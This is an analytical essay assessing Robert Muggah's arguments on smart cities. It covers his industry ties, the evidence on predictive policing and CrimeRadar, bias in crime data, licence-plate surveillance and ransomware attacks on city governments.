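# Robert Muggah on smart cities, urban surveillance and AI in city governance

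## Who Robert Muggah is and what he wants from a smart city

Robert Muggah is a political economist who writes about cities, crime and technology. He co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro that works on public security, and SecDev, a cybersecurity and digital risk firm. Since the mid-2010s he has written several essays on the smart city, meaning a city that uses networked sensors, data and software to run services such as traffic, utilities and policing. He thinks this technology can make cities safer and better run, but also that it can leave the poor further behind and give governments new means of control. He tries to hold both views in most of his writing on the subject.

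According to his World Economic Forum profile, Muggah has a doctorate from Oxford, started Igarapé in 2010, served three terms on the Forum's council on the future of cities and has advised on its Global Risks Report since 2018. In 2022 he set up an international task force on AI ethics and safety. The Global Parliament of Mayors, a network of city leaders, has called him its co-chair. The Forum's profile also lists paid work as a strategic adviser to Google, Meta, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), the consultancy McKinsey, the World Bank and UN agencies.

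These ties matter because some of the companies around him sell what he writes about. In February 2018 he and John de Boer wrote the lead essay in Developing Telecoms' report *Smart City Technologies in Emerging Markets*. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei and the cable operator Seacom sponsored the report. Muggah and de Boer wrote that predictive policing "could make our world safer", and asked for rules on who owns a city's data and how long a government may keep it. That October, Muggah published an essay with Rohit Aggarwala and Katie Hill that the Global Parliament of Mayors described as a joint work with Sidewalk Labs, the urban technology company of Google's parent, Alphabet. Hill's World Economic Forum profile lists Apple, the Omidyar Network and the advisory firm Dalberg, so the connection to Sidewalk Labs was probably Aggarwala's.

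That essay recommends CrimeRadar, Igarapé's crime-forecasting platform, and CopCast, a cheap body-camera app from Rio de Janeiro whose partner was Jigsaw, another Alphabet company. It does not mention Muggah's part in such tools, though his biography in the Developing Telecoms report credits him with developing police body cameras and "predictive crime dashboards". This does not show that a client paid for his opinion, and he has criticised large vendors by name, but it is a good reason to trust his general arguments somewhat more than his product recommendations.

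### How a smart city works

In *‘Smart’ Cities Are Surveilled Cities*, Muggah loosely defines a smart city as one that uses fast networks, sensors and phone apps to improve mobility, services, energy use and residents' general welfare. SCL's *The Promise and Perils of Smart Cities* describes the technology more precisely. Devices embedded in the city, such as security cameras, automatic toll booths and street lights that react to movement, produce continuous streams of data. Networks carry the data to management systems and control rooms, where software looks for patterns, and then either a person or the system itself acts on the result.

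Traffic lights show the whole chain. Most cities still gather the data for timing their signals by hand, as Townsend (2024), in *AI Can Build a Brighter Urban Future*, explains, with people counting cars at the junction. Google's Project Green Light, which started in about a dozen cities from Seattle to Jakarta, uses location data from smartphones instead, and AI works out a better signal pattern. Drivers contribute simply by having a phone in the car. Some cities go a step further and build a "digital twin", a computer model on which they can try out a change before making it; Madrid is doing this for traffic, pollution and mobility, according to Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar (2026), in *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?*

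It is easy to overestimate how much of this runs without people. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite a 2024 count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It found that 67 per cent of members used AI to improve public services, largely through chatbots, document processing and demand forecasts, while only 30 per cent used it in making policy. Those figures are two years old and cover countries rather than cities. But even Boston Consulting Group's *The AI-First City* (2026), which strongly favours automation, acknowledges that few cities can coordinate their services in real time after two decades of smart-city projects.

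### Technocrats, humanists and the bus lane

Muggah (2014), in *Are smart cities a bright idea for the Global South?*, divided smart-city enthusiasts into technocrats and humanists. Technocrats want a city in which all core functions run automatically. Officials and large technology firms plan it from the top to attract skilled workers and investment. Humanists start with the quality of life of existing residents. They want good public transport, efficient energy use, open data, stronger environmental protection and a say for residents in planning. Muggah also included "intelligent policing" among the humanist aims, so he did not associate police technology only with the technocrats. He sided with the humanists and gave Amsterdam as the model.

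Muggah worried that the new projects in Africa and Asia were mostly technocratic. His text, which OpenCanada first published, names developments such as Konza outside Nairobi and Eko Atlantic in Lagos, and India's plan for 100 smart cities. Many of the African developments were physically separate from the cities that had produced them. Governments were courting investors with low taxes and subsidies, and there were signs of large-scale evictions. Muggah feared enclaves for the well-off, with public money going into hardware and software while 1.3 billion slum dwellers waited for ordinary services. His evidence is thin, since he lists projects and repeats the fears of unnamed commentators but gives no figures on who moved in or what went unfunded as a result. He still expected smart cities to "almost certainly" do good in poorer countries, above all if the humanists prevailed.

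By 2018 he had turned the warning into a business case. In *Smart city experts should be looking to emerging markets. Here's why*, Muggah, Aggarwala and Hill argue that the industry has designed its products for a few hundred rich cities and then sold them, at high prices, to places they do not suit. They say this also makes the products less radical, because a company that designs for London or New York has to work around existing infrastructure, rigid institutions and fairly comfortable citizens who dislike risk. The need is greater, and there is less to work around, in cities where half the water leaks out of the mains or more than 40 per cent of residents walk or cycle on roads that nobody manages for them. They therefore expect the more radical inventions to come from poorer cities, which will also account for more than 90 per cent of urban population growth up to 2050.

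Their best example is bus rapid transit, which delivers much of the benefit of light rail at a fraction of the cost. Curitiba in Brazil invented it and Bogotá refined it. Western planners dismissed it for decades as a "poor man's subway", but cities from Los Angeles to Jakarta now run it. The example shows that a good idea can spread from a poorer city to a richer one, but it is weaker evidence about technology firms, because bus rapid transit is a way of organising buses and road space and doesn't require an app. The essay's digital examples are weaker. The authors qualify both a Ghanaian firm's blockchain land registry and a plan to print houses for under $4,000 with the words "if successful", and they admit that local entrepreneurs have so far had a disappointing record of expanding from one city to the next.

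They also write that no app or dashboard will end poverty or inequality, repair failing infrastructure or make up for weak institutions. But they see a role for technology in all seven sectors they discuss, from water supply to corruption.

### A programme for city hall

In *Ten Commandments for a Digital City*, Muggah and Carlo Ratti turn from the market to city government. Ratti is an architect who directs the Senseable City Lab at MIT and co-founded a design firm. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, carries the essay without a date, but the essay cites funding figures for 2020, so it is later than the other two.

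The authors recommend that a city set up a department for digital work, as Barcelona, Helsinki, Los Angeles and Singapore have done. A chief digital officer should run it and preferably answer to the city council, much as an auditor general does. Every middle manager should learn the basics of big data, machine learning and AI, so that suppliers are not the only ones who understand their products. Helsinki worked with local universities on a certificate that covers simple programming and the ethics of AI. Cities should publish their data for universities, start-ups and residents to use, as London does, rather than hoard or sell it. They should also use digital tools to find out quickly what residents think of a policy, then change it in response. The authors consider this last step the hardest, since few city governments now adjust their policies constantly.

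Lindsay (2025), in *Cities and Technology*, surveys urban technology projects and reaches much the same view on the first two points, that governments have to build up their own ability to assess, deploy and regulate technology. Muggah is less consistent on money. In 2018 he and his co-authors complained that foreign vendors saddle poorer cities with expensive systems. The *Ten Commandments* suggests vendor financing, in which the supplier pays for the whole project up front and the city repays it over a longer period, as a way to spare the budget. This may be the only option for a city with little cash, but it can easily leave the city with the kind of financial burden he complained about in 2018.

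In the passage on feedback, Muggah and Ratti look forward to "visual AI" that can show a city how well a new bench or water fountain works, and they promise extraordinary rewards to the first city to get there. The deeper problem is that software can judge a bench only by watching the people on it: how many sit down, for how long, at what hours, and perhaps what kind of people they are. A planner with a clipboard can collect some of this in an afternoon, but a camera stays in place and keeps recording. It can hardly distinguish a popular bench from one where the same homeless man sleeps every night unless it records something about the man.

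A camera at the bench can count everyone who sits down, including people who would never attend a public meeting or fill in a comment form. Ratti has made this kind of argument elsewhere; Oliver Wyman Forum's *How nature and AI can make cities more human* reports his view that technology can reveal urban life as people really experience it. Engineers can also make the camera much less intrusive by having it count heads and discard the picture immediately, and a city can limit the trial to two weeks and put a notice on the lamp post. The *Ten Commandments* do call for privacy safeguards and for security by design, which means building protections into a system from the start, but they do so in the section on hackers, where the concern is data theft rather than a city collecting too much. They set no limit on what the camera may record, and one commandment earlier they tell cities to share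 their data freely. A city that followed both pieces of advice would need a rule about what never to collect. The same passage also recommends participatory budgeting, in which a city asks residents to help decide how to spend public money.

Muggah recognizes the danger of surveillance when others do the watching. In March 2023 he warned in The Daily Star that powerful predictive tools would strengthen surveillance by authoritarian regimes. In 2025 Muggah and Ratti, in *The New Metropolises of the Authoritarians*, attacked the "freedom cities" that Donald Trump and several Silicon Valley investors want to build, lightly regulated new towns in which company boards would replace elected government. They see the plans as enclaves for the rich, kept in order by algorithms and surveillance. The concern resembles the one from 2014, which was about African property developers. Muggah and Ratti would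 still use new towns for experiments, provided that residents' assemblies run them. For Muggah, then, whether a sensor is good or bad depends mostly on who governs it, so his position relies heavily on the quality of city governments.

### Faster, or not at all

People who want more automation find this programme slow. Boston Consulting Group argues that fragmented data and isolated departments have held cities back, and that AI should become the "core engine" that senses what is happening, interprets it and coordinates the response across the whole city. The firm sells advice to governments, but the complaint is real. When a water main bursts under a busy road, a city will respond badly if the bus operator, the ambulance service and the traffic controllers each find out separately. *Smart Cities in the Agentic AI Era* (2026) goes further and describes AI systems that act on their own on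 behalf of citizens and institutions, as well as self-driving transport and robots that maintain the streets. Supporters can also argue that automation is fairer, because software applies the same rule to every applicant and a tired clerk may not.

Goldsmith and Yang, who work at Harvard's Bloomberg Center for Cities, give the most useful reply, because they accept much of this. They write about discretion, an official's freedom to choose between courses of action within the limits of the job. Scholars have usually seen it as in tension with accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it, because decisions tailored to individual cases are less uniform and harder to audit. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion by taking over routine decisions and leaving staff with the complicated ones, along with better data for making them. They say it also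 lets managers see more of what their staff do and citizens find out more for themselves.

The same shift can also spread responsibility so widely among the official, the manager and the supplier that nobody answers for a mistake. Records can mislead too. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which a monitoring system logged what social workers decided but not how much judgement they had used. Their remedy, "accountable discretion", combines equal access to AI for staff and citizens, flexible administrative structures, sound data governance, human-led decisions, and oversight that involves residents. The paper is mainly conceptual and uses cases as illustration, so it cannot show how often things go well. It does reveal a gap in the *Ten Commandments*. Muggah and Ratti want cities to respond to feedback at once, but they never say which official may change course in response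 or who takes the blame if the change is bad.

Others would drop the smart city altogether. In the same month as Muggah's first essay, Gurstein (2014), in *Smart Cities vs. Smart Communities*, called such programmes in poorer countries "gold mines for consultants, hardware and software companies" that move resources from the poor to the rich. Naked Capitalism's *Why Futuristic, Tech-Centered ‘Smart City’ Projects Are Destined To Fail* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia has scaled back The Line, a planned city 170 kilometres long for up to nine million people. It cites South Korea's Songdo as an example of the same mistake, though Muggah's 2014 essay had included Songdo among the places people called the future of city living. The National's *Resilient, not smart, cities are most important for emerging markets* argues that other priorities come first, citing Nigeria, where only 60 per cent of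 homes had electricity.

Muggah has a decent defence against the charge of waste, since he has made much of the same criticism himself and wants cities to start from a practical problem. Official thinking has also moved towards his view. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes forthcoming international guidelines that shift the focus from technology to people and treat the smart city as a process that involves residents rather than a fixed set of devices.

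The criticism about power is harder for Muggah to answer. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Cities and the Global South's Surveillance Trap* treats these systems as infrastructure for the state. Once a city links them to public databases, they can shape who gets welfare, housing or a visit from the police. Where nobody can hold the state to account, they let it monitor more without making it any more accountable. Chinese firms such as Huawei dominate the market in poorer countries, often backed by cheap state loans. A humane vision statement does not change any of this. Muggah's answer depends on capable city governments that residents can hold to account, and every city the *Ten Commandments* cite as an example, from Amsterdam to Singapore, is in a rich country. The 2018 essay lists weak institutions among the things technology cannot fix, so his programme looks most workable where the danger is smallest.

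The Mayors AI Forum is one attempt to give cities more influence over AI. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, announced it at the CityLab summit in Madrid in 2026, and its ten founding members include Bogotá, Buenos Aires, Nairobi, London and Tokyo. Mayors will deal directly with AI developers, compare what they have tried and take positions on policy, according to Government Technology's *International Mayors AI Forum Looks to Wield Local Influence* (2026). This is close to Muggah and Ratti's first commandment, that cities should shape digital change instead of having it happen to them. So far the forum offers research, contacts and a platform, but a mayor who wants better terms from a supplier still has to negotiate them into the contract.

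## Does crime prediction make cities safer?

Muggah's case for crime prediction starts from the way crime clusters. *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?*, Muggah's 2017 essay for the World Economic Forum, reports that less than 2 per cent of Rio de Janeiro's street blocks account for roughly 80 per cent of its lethal violence. Reported crime in some neighbourhoods varies forty-fold within a week. Police who know the pattern can arrive before a crime happens. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) reports that crime was also concentrated in Bogotá, where 2 per cent of street segments had a quarter of the city's crime and all of its murders between 2012 and 2015, but received less than 10 per cent of effective patrol time.

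The murder figures are a little less striking than they look. Rio has about 1,000 murders a year, which can affect at most 1,000 blocks, so most blocks in such a large city will have none, however the murders are distributed. For prevention, it matters more whether crime recurs on the same blocks the next year. More common crimes, such as robbery, are a better guide to that.

In 2018 Muggah named his wider programme "agile security" in *How smart tech helps cities fight terrorism and crime*. It combines data-driven policing of specific problems with changes to the built environment, such as street lights, vehicle barriers, community centres and low-rise housing. It also requires connected sensors, police chiefs who will concentrate on hot spots (small areas with a lot of crime), and consultation with residents. Crime prediction, the part his own institute built, is only one part of agile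 security.

### The aftershock model

Muggah traces the mathematics to seismology. An earthquake makes further quakes nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same, because burglars return to streets they know. The model he names is the "epidemic-type aftershock sequence". Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and calculate the expected crime rate in each:

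λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, which reflects lasting features of the place. The sum has one term for each past crime in the box, which happened at time tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which the extra risk fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.1 crimes a day, an average of 0.3 follow-on crimes per crime and a decay rate of 0.2 a day. One day after a single burglary, the extra risk is 0.3 × 0.2 × e^(−0.2), or about 0.049, so the box's total is about 0.149 crimes a day. After a week, the total is about 0.115. A second burglary would add its own extra risk. Each crime sets off fewer than one other on average, so the chain of follow-on crimes eventually ends.

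Each day the software ranks all the boxes and gives officers the top 20. A box with a background rate of 0.15 and no recent crime would rank just above the one in the example, so the list tends to fill with places where crime is usually high. When Mohler and colleagues tested the model in one division of Los Angeles, 97 per cent of the boxes it chose were the same the next day and 62 per cent were the same a month later.

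### CrimeRadar

The Igarapé Institute launched CrimeRadar in August 2016, during the Rio Olympics, with the analytics firm Via Science and the software company Mosaico. Via Science's algorithm used more than 14 million official crime records, going back to 2010, to estimate relative risk for different places, days and hours. The app showed these estimates on a green-to-red map of greater Rio, and a second view showed where crime had occurred over the past 12 months. It was free for anyone to use, whereas other forecasting tools served only the police. Muggah hoped that residents would plan safer routes and press politicians for improvements, and he cited a survey of "dozens of users" as evidence that the app worked.

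As precautions, the designers showed risk in coarse blocks of about 250 metres, removed details that might identify victims, and excluded unreliable data, including data from areas that public services had long neglected. Excluding this data stops bad records from producing a false forecast, but it also leaves people in those areas, who are among the most likely to need protection, with a poorer forecast or none. Muggah does not explain how the map coloured such places. If it showed them in green, a visitor could easily have mistaken missing data for safety.

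Muggah also called CrimeRadar "open-source", in an essay where he complained that nobody can see inside the proprietary algorithms police use. Two years later, Aguirre, Badran and Muggah (2019) described Via Science's software as "proprietary" in *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a case study for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Muggah may have meant that the crime data were open to the public, which was a real gain in Rio. CrimeRadar's forecasting engine was not open-source in the usual sense, which is that anyone may read and reuse the code.

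The ITU case study is worse. It credits CrimeRadar with better safety, more economic activity, cheaper patrols and even lower carbon emissions from police cars, but measures none of these effects. The Rio app was for residents and tourists, so it is hard to see how it could have shortened police patrols. The study also describes the tool as taking in new crime data as they became available, but three months earlier Aguirre, Badran and Muggah (2019) had noted in *Future Crime* that the algorithm and data were no longer being updated. The case study carries its authors' names, but an official from Smart Dubai edited it, so they may not have written all of these claims.

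From 2018 Igarapé worked with the military police of Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil, on a police version of CrimeRadar for planning patrols. *Future Crime* announced a randomised controlled trial in 2020 to measure crime, its displacement to other streets, response times and public trust. No results appear to be public, and it is unclear whether the trial took place. Igarapé's later account of CrimeRadar mentions a prize from the civil police of Brazil's Federal District and offers the tool to other forces, but includes no trial findings.

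Santa Catarina's police could take part in such an experiment. *De-escalation technology* (2021) reports a 2018 trial of body cameras with 450 of the state's officers. Commenting on a study of community policing in the same state, Muggah asked for evidence-based evaluation "including in areas where it is considered a resounding success", according to the Igarapé Institute. CrimeRadar has not yet publicly met that standard.

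### Where the 40 per cent comes from

In the 2018 essay, Muggah writes that data-driven tools can cut crime by as much as 40 per cent and deaths by up to 10 per cent. He took both figures from a report published the same month by McKinsey, a firm he has advised. McKinsey used a model to estimate what a range of security technologies could achieve together in a favourable city, and nobody had measured such a fall in a real one.

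McKinsey's estimate for predictive policing alone is much lower. Aguirre and colleagues report it in *Future Crime* as 9.7 to 11.1 per cent, depending on how much crime a city has, how concentrated it is and how well the emergency services respond. Igarapé claims on its CrimeRadar page that crime mapping and prediction systems can lower crime by as much as 40 per cent, about four times the figure in its co-founder's paper. The page no longer mentions McKinsey or the other technologies. The Igarapé Institute's Portuguese version also changes the 10 per cent cut in "fatalities" to a cut in homicides.

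### What happened when police tried it

The best result for the software comes from Los Angeles. Mohler and colleagues had an algorithm and a human analyst each choose the day's boxes, then randomly chose which set to give officers. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Over 510 days in three divisions, 4.2 per cent of the targeted crimes occurred in the algorithm's boxes and 2.2 per cent in the analysts' boxes. Both shares are small because the boxes covered about 1 per cent of the land or less. The researchers estimated that patrols following the software reduced crime by 7.4 per cent on average, while patrols following the analysts had no statistically significant effect.

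That is a careful design, but *Future Crime* notes that the founders of PredPol, which sells this kind of forecast, ran the evaluation. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. In Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that extra patrols at predicted hot spots reduced serious violence, though the effect was significant only for foot patrols, not car patrols. The Pittsburgh researchers also found that a simple moving average of past crime captured more crime than the aftershock model.

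The closest test of what a Latin American city would gain from buying such a product took place in Montevideo. Galiani and Jaitman (2023), in *Predictive Policing in a Developing Country*, randomly gave half the precincts American prediction software and left the other half with local crime analysts. They found no statistically significant difference in crime, and the analysts were more cost-effective. In a second experiment, a specially trained force patrolled chosen areas. It spent 20 per cent more time in its assigned areas than officers without the training, and robberies fell by 30 per cent, but only during high-crime shifts. The training seems to have mattered more than how the patrol areas were chosen.

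Even a perfect forecast is useful only if police can reduce crime once they arrive. *Place-based interventions at scale*, by Blattman, Green and colleagues, describes an experiment on 1,919 high-crime streets in Bogotá. In 2016 the city doubled patrols on some of them for eight months and improved city services on others. Property crime tended to move to nearby streets. In their 2019 summary, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a total fall in crime of more than 2 to 3 per cent, but found suggestive evidence of a 5 per cent fall in homicide and rape. Muggah could fairly point out that these are the crimes a city most wants to prevent. In *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2022) found that more police presence did reduce crime in a hot-spot programme in Montevideo, though their study compared areas over time and did not assign them at random.

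The annex to *Future Crime* lists 13 uses of prediction around the world, and the largest claims come from the weakest methods. La Plata in Argentina reported 40 per cent less crime in its hot spots. Richmond, Virginia, reported 32 per cent fewer murders, and police in Santiago, Chile, claimed "an effectiveness of 89%". The annex marks all three as reports without an evaluation. Only the Los Angeles and Shreveport entries are randomised trials of crime reduction, and their results conflict.

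Policing hot spots can prevent some crime, at least where officers turn up and know what to do. The case that software adds much to the work of a competent local analyst is weak, and the one direct trial in Latin America goes against it. This evidence does not support a promise of 40 per cent.

### Two districts

The main objection to crime prediction is that it learns from police records, which partly reflect where police patrol. Muggah himself warns of "vicious feedback loops" in the 2018 essay. For example, two districts, east and west, might have the same number of drug offences every day, but because of past patrols the east has 11 offences on file and the west has 10. The software sends the only patrol to the east because it has more records. The patrol finds five offences a day there and none in the west. After ten days the east has 61 records and the west still has 10, which seems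 to confirm the software's prediction even though both districts have the same number of offences.

HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises research on this mechanism by the statistician Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They fed drug arrests from Oakland, California, into a model of the kind PredPol uses, and it concentrated police in neighbourhoods where ethnic minorities live. PredPol replied that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. This is a serious defence, because victims usually report burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80 per cent of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and 6 per cent from police at the scene. With data mostly from victims and witnesses, the loop in the example would develop much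 more slowly. Patrols may also reduce the number of records by deterring crime. The 20,000 hot-spot patrols in Pittsburgh led to only four arrests, so they added few arrest records.

But victims do not report crime equally everywhere. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how this affects crime prediction. They simulated about six years of crime to match survey figures for Bogotá's 19 urban districts, where between 13 and 33 per cent of victims had gone to the police. They trained an aftershock model only on the crimes that victims would have reported, and had it choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares.

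The model predicted only 20.4 per cent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13 per cent of victims reported crimes, but 126.1 per cent in Kennedy, where 28 per cent did. On average, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. This error can occur without patrols discovering any crime, so it is different from the feedback loop, and leaving out arrest data does not remove it. Nor does it simply follow income, since Usaquén includes some of Bogotá's richest neighbourhoods and Rafael Uribe Uribe is much poorer.

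Akpinar and colleagues tried scaling up each forecast to account for the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots per district nearly right, but the model still often put them in the wrong squares, because reporting also varies within a district in ways that no survey captures. The crimes are simulated, and the model leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. The results therefore show how large the error can get under plausible conditions, and a real system in Bogotá might do better or worse.

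People make the same mistake without software. Suppose one neighbourhood has 120 reports and its residents report 75 per cent of crimes, while another has 100 reports and a rate of 50 per cent. The first had 160 crimes and the second had 200. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, gave problems like this to 182 captains of Colombia's national police. The captains chose correctly 77 per cent of the time when reporting rates made no difference to the answer, but only 41 per cent of the time when they did. An algorithm that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, because the officers who most needed it overruled it. The paper is a draft, so its numbers may change. If the finding holds, a fairer algorithm will do little good unless officers also learn why its advice differs from the raw count of reports.

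### Who answers for the forecast

Muggah responds to the critics by attaching conditions to the tool. In *Future Crime*, he and his co-authors say the licence for the police version will require every force that uses it to meet five conditions, which they took from a group of researchers on fairness in machine learning. The Igarapé Institute later specified who is accountable for each condition.

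| Criterion | What it requires | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A way for people outside the force to seek redress, and a named role inside it for fixing problems | Police |
| Explainability | An account of the forecasts and data in non-technical words | Police |
| Accuracy | A record of the sources of error and uncertainty | Police |
| Fairness | Forecasts that do not harm some groups unjustly | Police |
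| Auditability | Documentation and access that let outsiders examine the algorithm | Igarapé |

*Future Crime* treats privacy separately from that list, as something that should be "paramount" when police decide whether to use sensor data, and reprints the European Union's rules on personal data in law enforcement. CrimeRadar forecasts where crime will happen, so it avoids the worst privacy problems of person-based prediction, where software estimates the risk that a particular person will commit or suffer a crime. *Future Crime* is sceptical about person-based prediction. It cites an evaluation of Chicago's list of people at high risk of gun violence, which found that those on it were no more likely than others to be shot but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

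The division of labour is odd because a police force can reasonably answer for redress, since it controls what its officers do, but is poorly placed to explain or test an algorithm that somebody else wrote. To assess fairness, it would also have to judge its own records. Igarapé says it has tested the algorithm for fairness, but gives no figures. It also promises to make an audit possible, but does not say who will carry one out or what happens to a force that fails. Muggah had asked for more in 2017, when he called for independent audits of both algorithms and data, with compliance requirements and protection for whistle-blowers.

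The practical advice in *Future Crime* is better than the list. Police should record whether a citizen reported each incident or an officer found it on patrol, so that analysts can separate the two and weaken the feedback loop. They should also look for gaps in reporting before they trust a forecast. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to look for such gaps by comparing similar areas to find places where the records look inconsistent, though it cannot tell how much crime is missing. Muggah and his co-authors also warn that small and medium-sized forces in poorer countries may gain more from training analysts to use standard, often free, software than from buying an expensive forecasting package. Montevideo's trial later suggested the same.

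## Is surveillance the greatest danger of a connected city?

Muggah worries more about the internet of things, meaning everyday devices with a network connection, from street lights to ticket scanners. Billions of these devices have hardly any protection, so a more connected city gives attackers more ways to stop its services. In *‘Smart’ Cities Are Surveilled Cities*, published in Foreign Policy in April 2021, he and Greg Walton, a colleague at SecDev, write that facial recognition and related tools are "far from the most worrisome feature of smart cities". Several earlier paragraphs of the article are still critical of surveillance. Muggah and Walton write that "smart" is increasingly "a euphemism for surveillance", and they describe Shanghai, where an Alibaba system oversees more than 1,100 facial recognition cameras, and where satellites, drones and fixed cameras capture over 20 million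 images a day.

The essay builds on an earlier article, *Designing Digital Safety into the Smart City* (Muggah 2020), which listed three risks: cyberattack, mass surveillance and discrimination by algorithms, including in crime prediction. Muggah put cyberattack first, but he also called the growing capacity for surveillance "an intrinsic property" of smart cities. This makes it awkward to rank surveillance second, because a city can't repair an intrinsic property the way it can repair a security flaw.

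### How one device exposes a city

A connected street light has a network address, software and usually a password. An attacker who finds the address can try the factory password or a known flaw in the software. Once inside, the attacker can look for other machines on the same network, such as the payroll server or the controls of a pumping station. Security specialists use the term "attack surface" for all the points where an outsider could try to get in, and every new device adds to it.

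Suppose attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into any given device in a year, and that each device is independent of the others. The chance that they get into at least one of *n* devices is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance of at least one break-in is about 1 per cent for 100 devices, 10 per cent for 1,000 and 63 per cent for 10,000. Muggah and Walton write that the risks grow "exponentially" as cities become more connected, but in this example the expected number of break-ins rises only in proportion to the number of devices. The number of routes by which one device could be used to attack another rises faster, reaching almost 100 million for 10,000 devices on a single open network. If the city splits them into 100 separate networks of 100 devices each, about 990,000 routes remain, or 1 per cent. Real break-ins are not independent, however, because if a city buys 10,000 identical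 street lights, they all have the same flaws.

A break-in causes a loss of privacy when the attacker reaches stored data. Removing names is often not enough, because anonymised surveillance data can still reveal who people are, as Muggah notes in the 2020 article. If a travel card enters the same suburban station every weekday at ten past seven and leaves at the stop beside a cancer clinic every second Thursday, a neighbour or an employer could probably work out whose it is. Residents can do little to protect themselves because, as the Belfer Center at Harvard points out, nobody can individually opt out of a neighbourhood.

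Cyberattack and surveillance are hard to rank as separate dangers, because a thief can steal only the data a city has collected. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, argues that cities which avoid collecting data they don't need also avoid security problems and unwanted interest from the police. Muggah and Walton want new technology to avoid "disproportionate surveillance", but most of their advice is about guarding data and devices rather than collecting less data.

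### When the camera works

A city could secure every device and still have a surveillance problem. The 2026 dispute over licence-plate readers in the United States is good evidence, because it is mostly about what authorised users can do.

A plate reader is a camera on a roadside pole that records the plate number and characteristics of each passing vehicle. Volunteers have mapped more than 135,000 of them, and Flock Safety made four out of five, according to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026). Flock says its cameras do not identify the people in a car or record continuously. But police can usually find out who owns a car, and sightings from enough cameras form a record of where it has been.

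In August 2026, authorities in Kentucky arrested a police officer who had allegedly used the cameras to track an ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees over alleged abuse the same month. Better passwords or encryption would probably not have helped, because their jobs gave these people access. A defender of the cameras could reply that this was misuse, and that the arrest and dismissals show the rules can be enforced.

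Normal use is harder to defend in this way. A license plate reader on a road with 10,000 cars a day will accumulate 300,000 sightings if the police keep them for 30 days, nearly all of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Flock has now cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, which would reduce the total to 70,000. This is an improvement, and it leaves less for a hacker to steal, but it does not stop an officer from searching for the same car every week and keeping the results.

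The same records can show who drove to a protest. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) argues that Flock has built a system that can track dissenters and that the law has not caught up. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that police in India have already used facial recognition to find protesters. People who know this may stay at home, so the system can change behaviour even when nobody breaks a rule. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people who stay away leave no record. The American evidence of stalking by officers is much stronger than the evidence of a chilling effect on protest.

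Cameras may also help police solve crimes. Kenneth Gray, who teaches criminal justice at the University of New Haven, told ABC News that some unsolved crimes might have been solved if a camera had been nearby. Many cities have decided that this isn't reason enough to keep their cameras. Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone (TechSpot, *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*, 2026). But dropping Flock doesn't always end the surveillance, because some cities are switching to rival firms that privacy experts consider no better (Diaz, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, 2026).

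### When the city's computers go down

Evidence from the same summer also supports Muggah's side. Early on 7 August 2026, malware infected the network of Suisun City, California, and disrupted emergency call routing, police and fire dispatch, and access to records, according to SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026). The city shut down its whole network, closed City Hall and declared a state of emergency. Police and firefighters could still respond to calls through the county's dispatch centre. Coker (2026), in *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident*, reports that attackers hit two other local authorities within about a week.

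Other attacks did less damage. Lancaster, Ohio, took its computers offline after alerts on 6 August of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The city had still not fully recovered three weeks later, but the attack did not directly affect emergency calls or water, as Topping (2026) reports in *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline*. In October, a security incident in Columbia, South Carolina, disrupted licensing, permits and service requests, but the police, fire service and water system kept working, according to DysruptionHub's *Network security incident disrupts Columbia’s online services in South Carolina* (2026).

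These cases support Muggah's claim that cities are easy targets, but they do little to test his and Walton's claim that a city becomes more exposed as it gets smarter. The attacks hit ordinary city computers and, in Suisun City, emergency dispatch. Muggah acknowledged in 2020 that most attacks so far had hit old, neglected systems and that most cities were "still generally 'dumb'". He feared what would happen once power, water and transport were connected as well. He may still prove right, but ransomware attacks on city offices can't establish that. He is also imprecise about the attacks. He writes that about 70 per cent of American ransomware attacks reported in 2018 targeted critical infrastructure, but the headline of the article he cites is about attacks on state and local governments in 2019.

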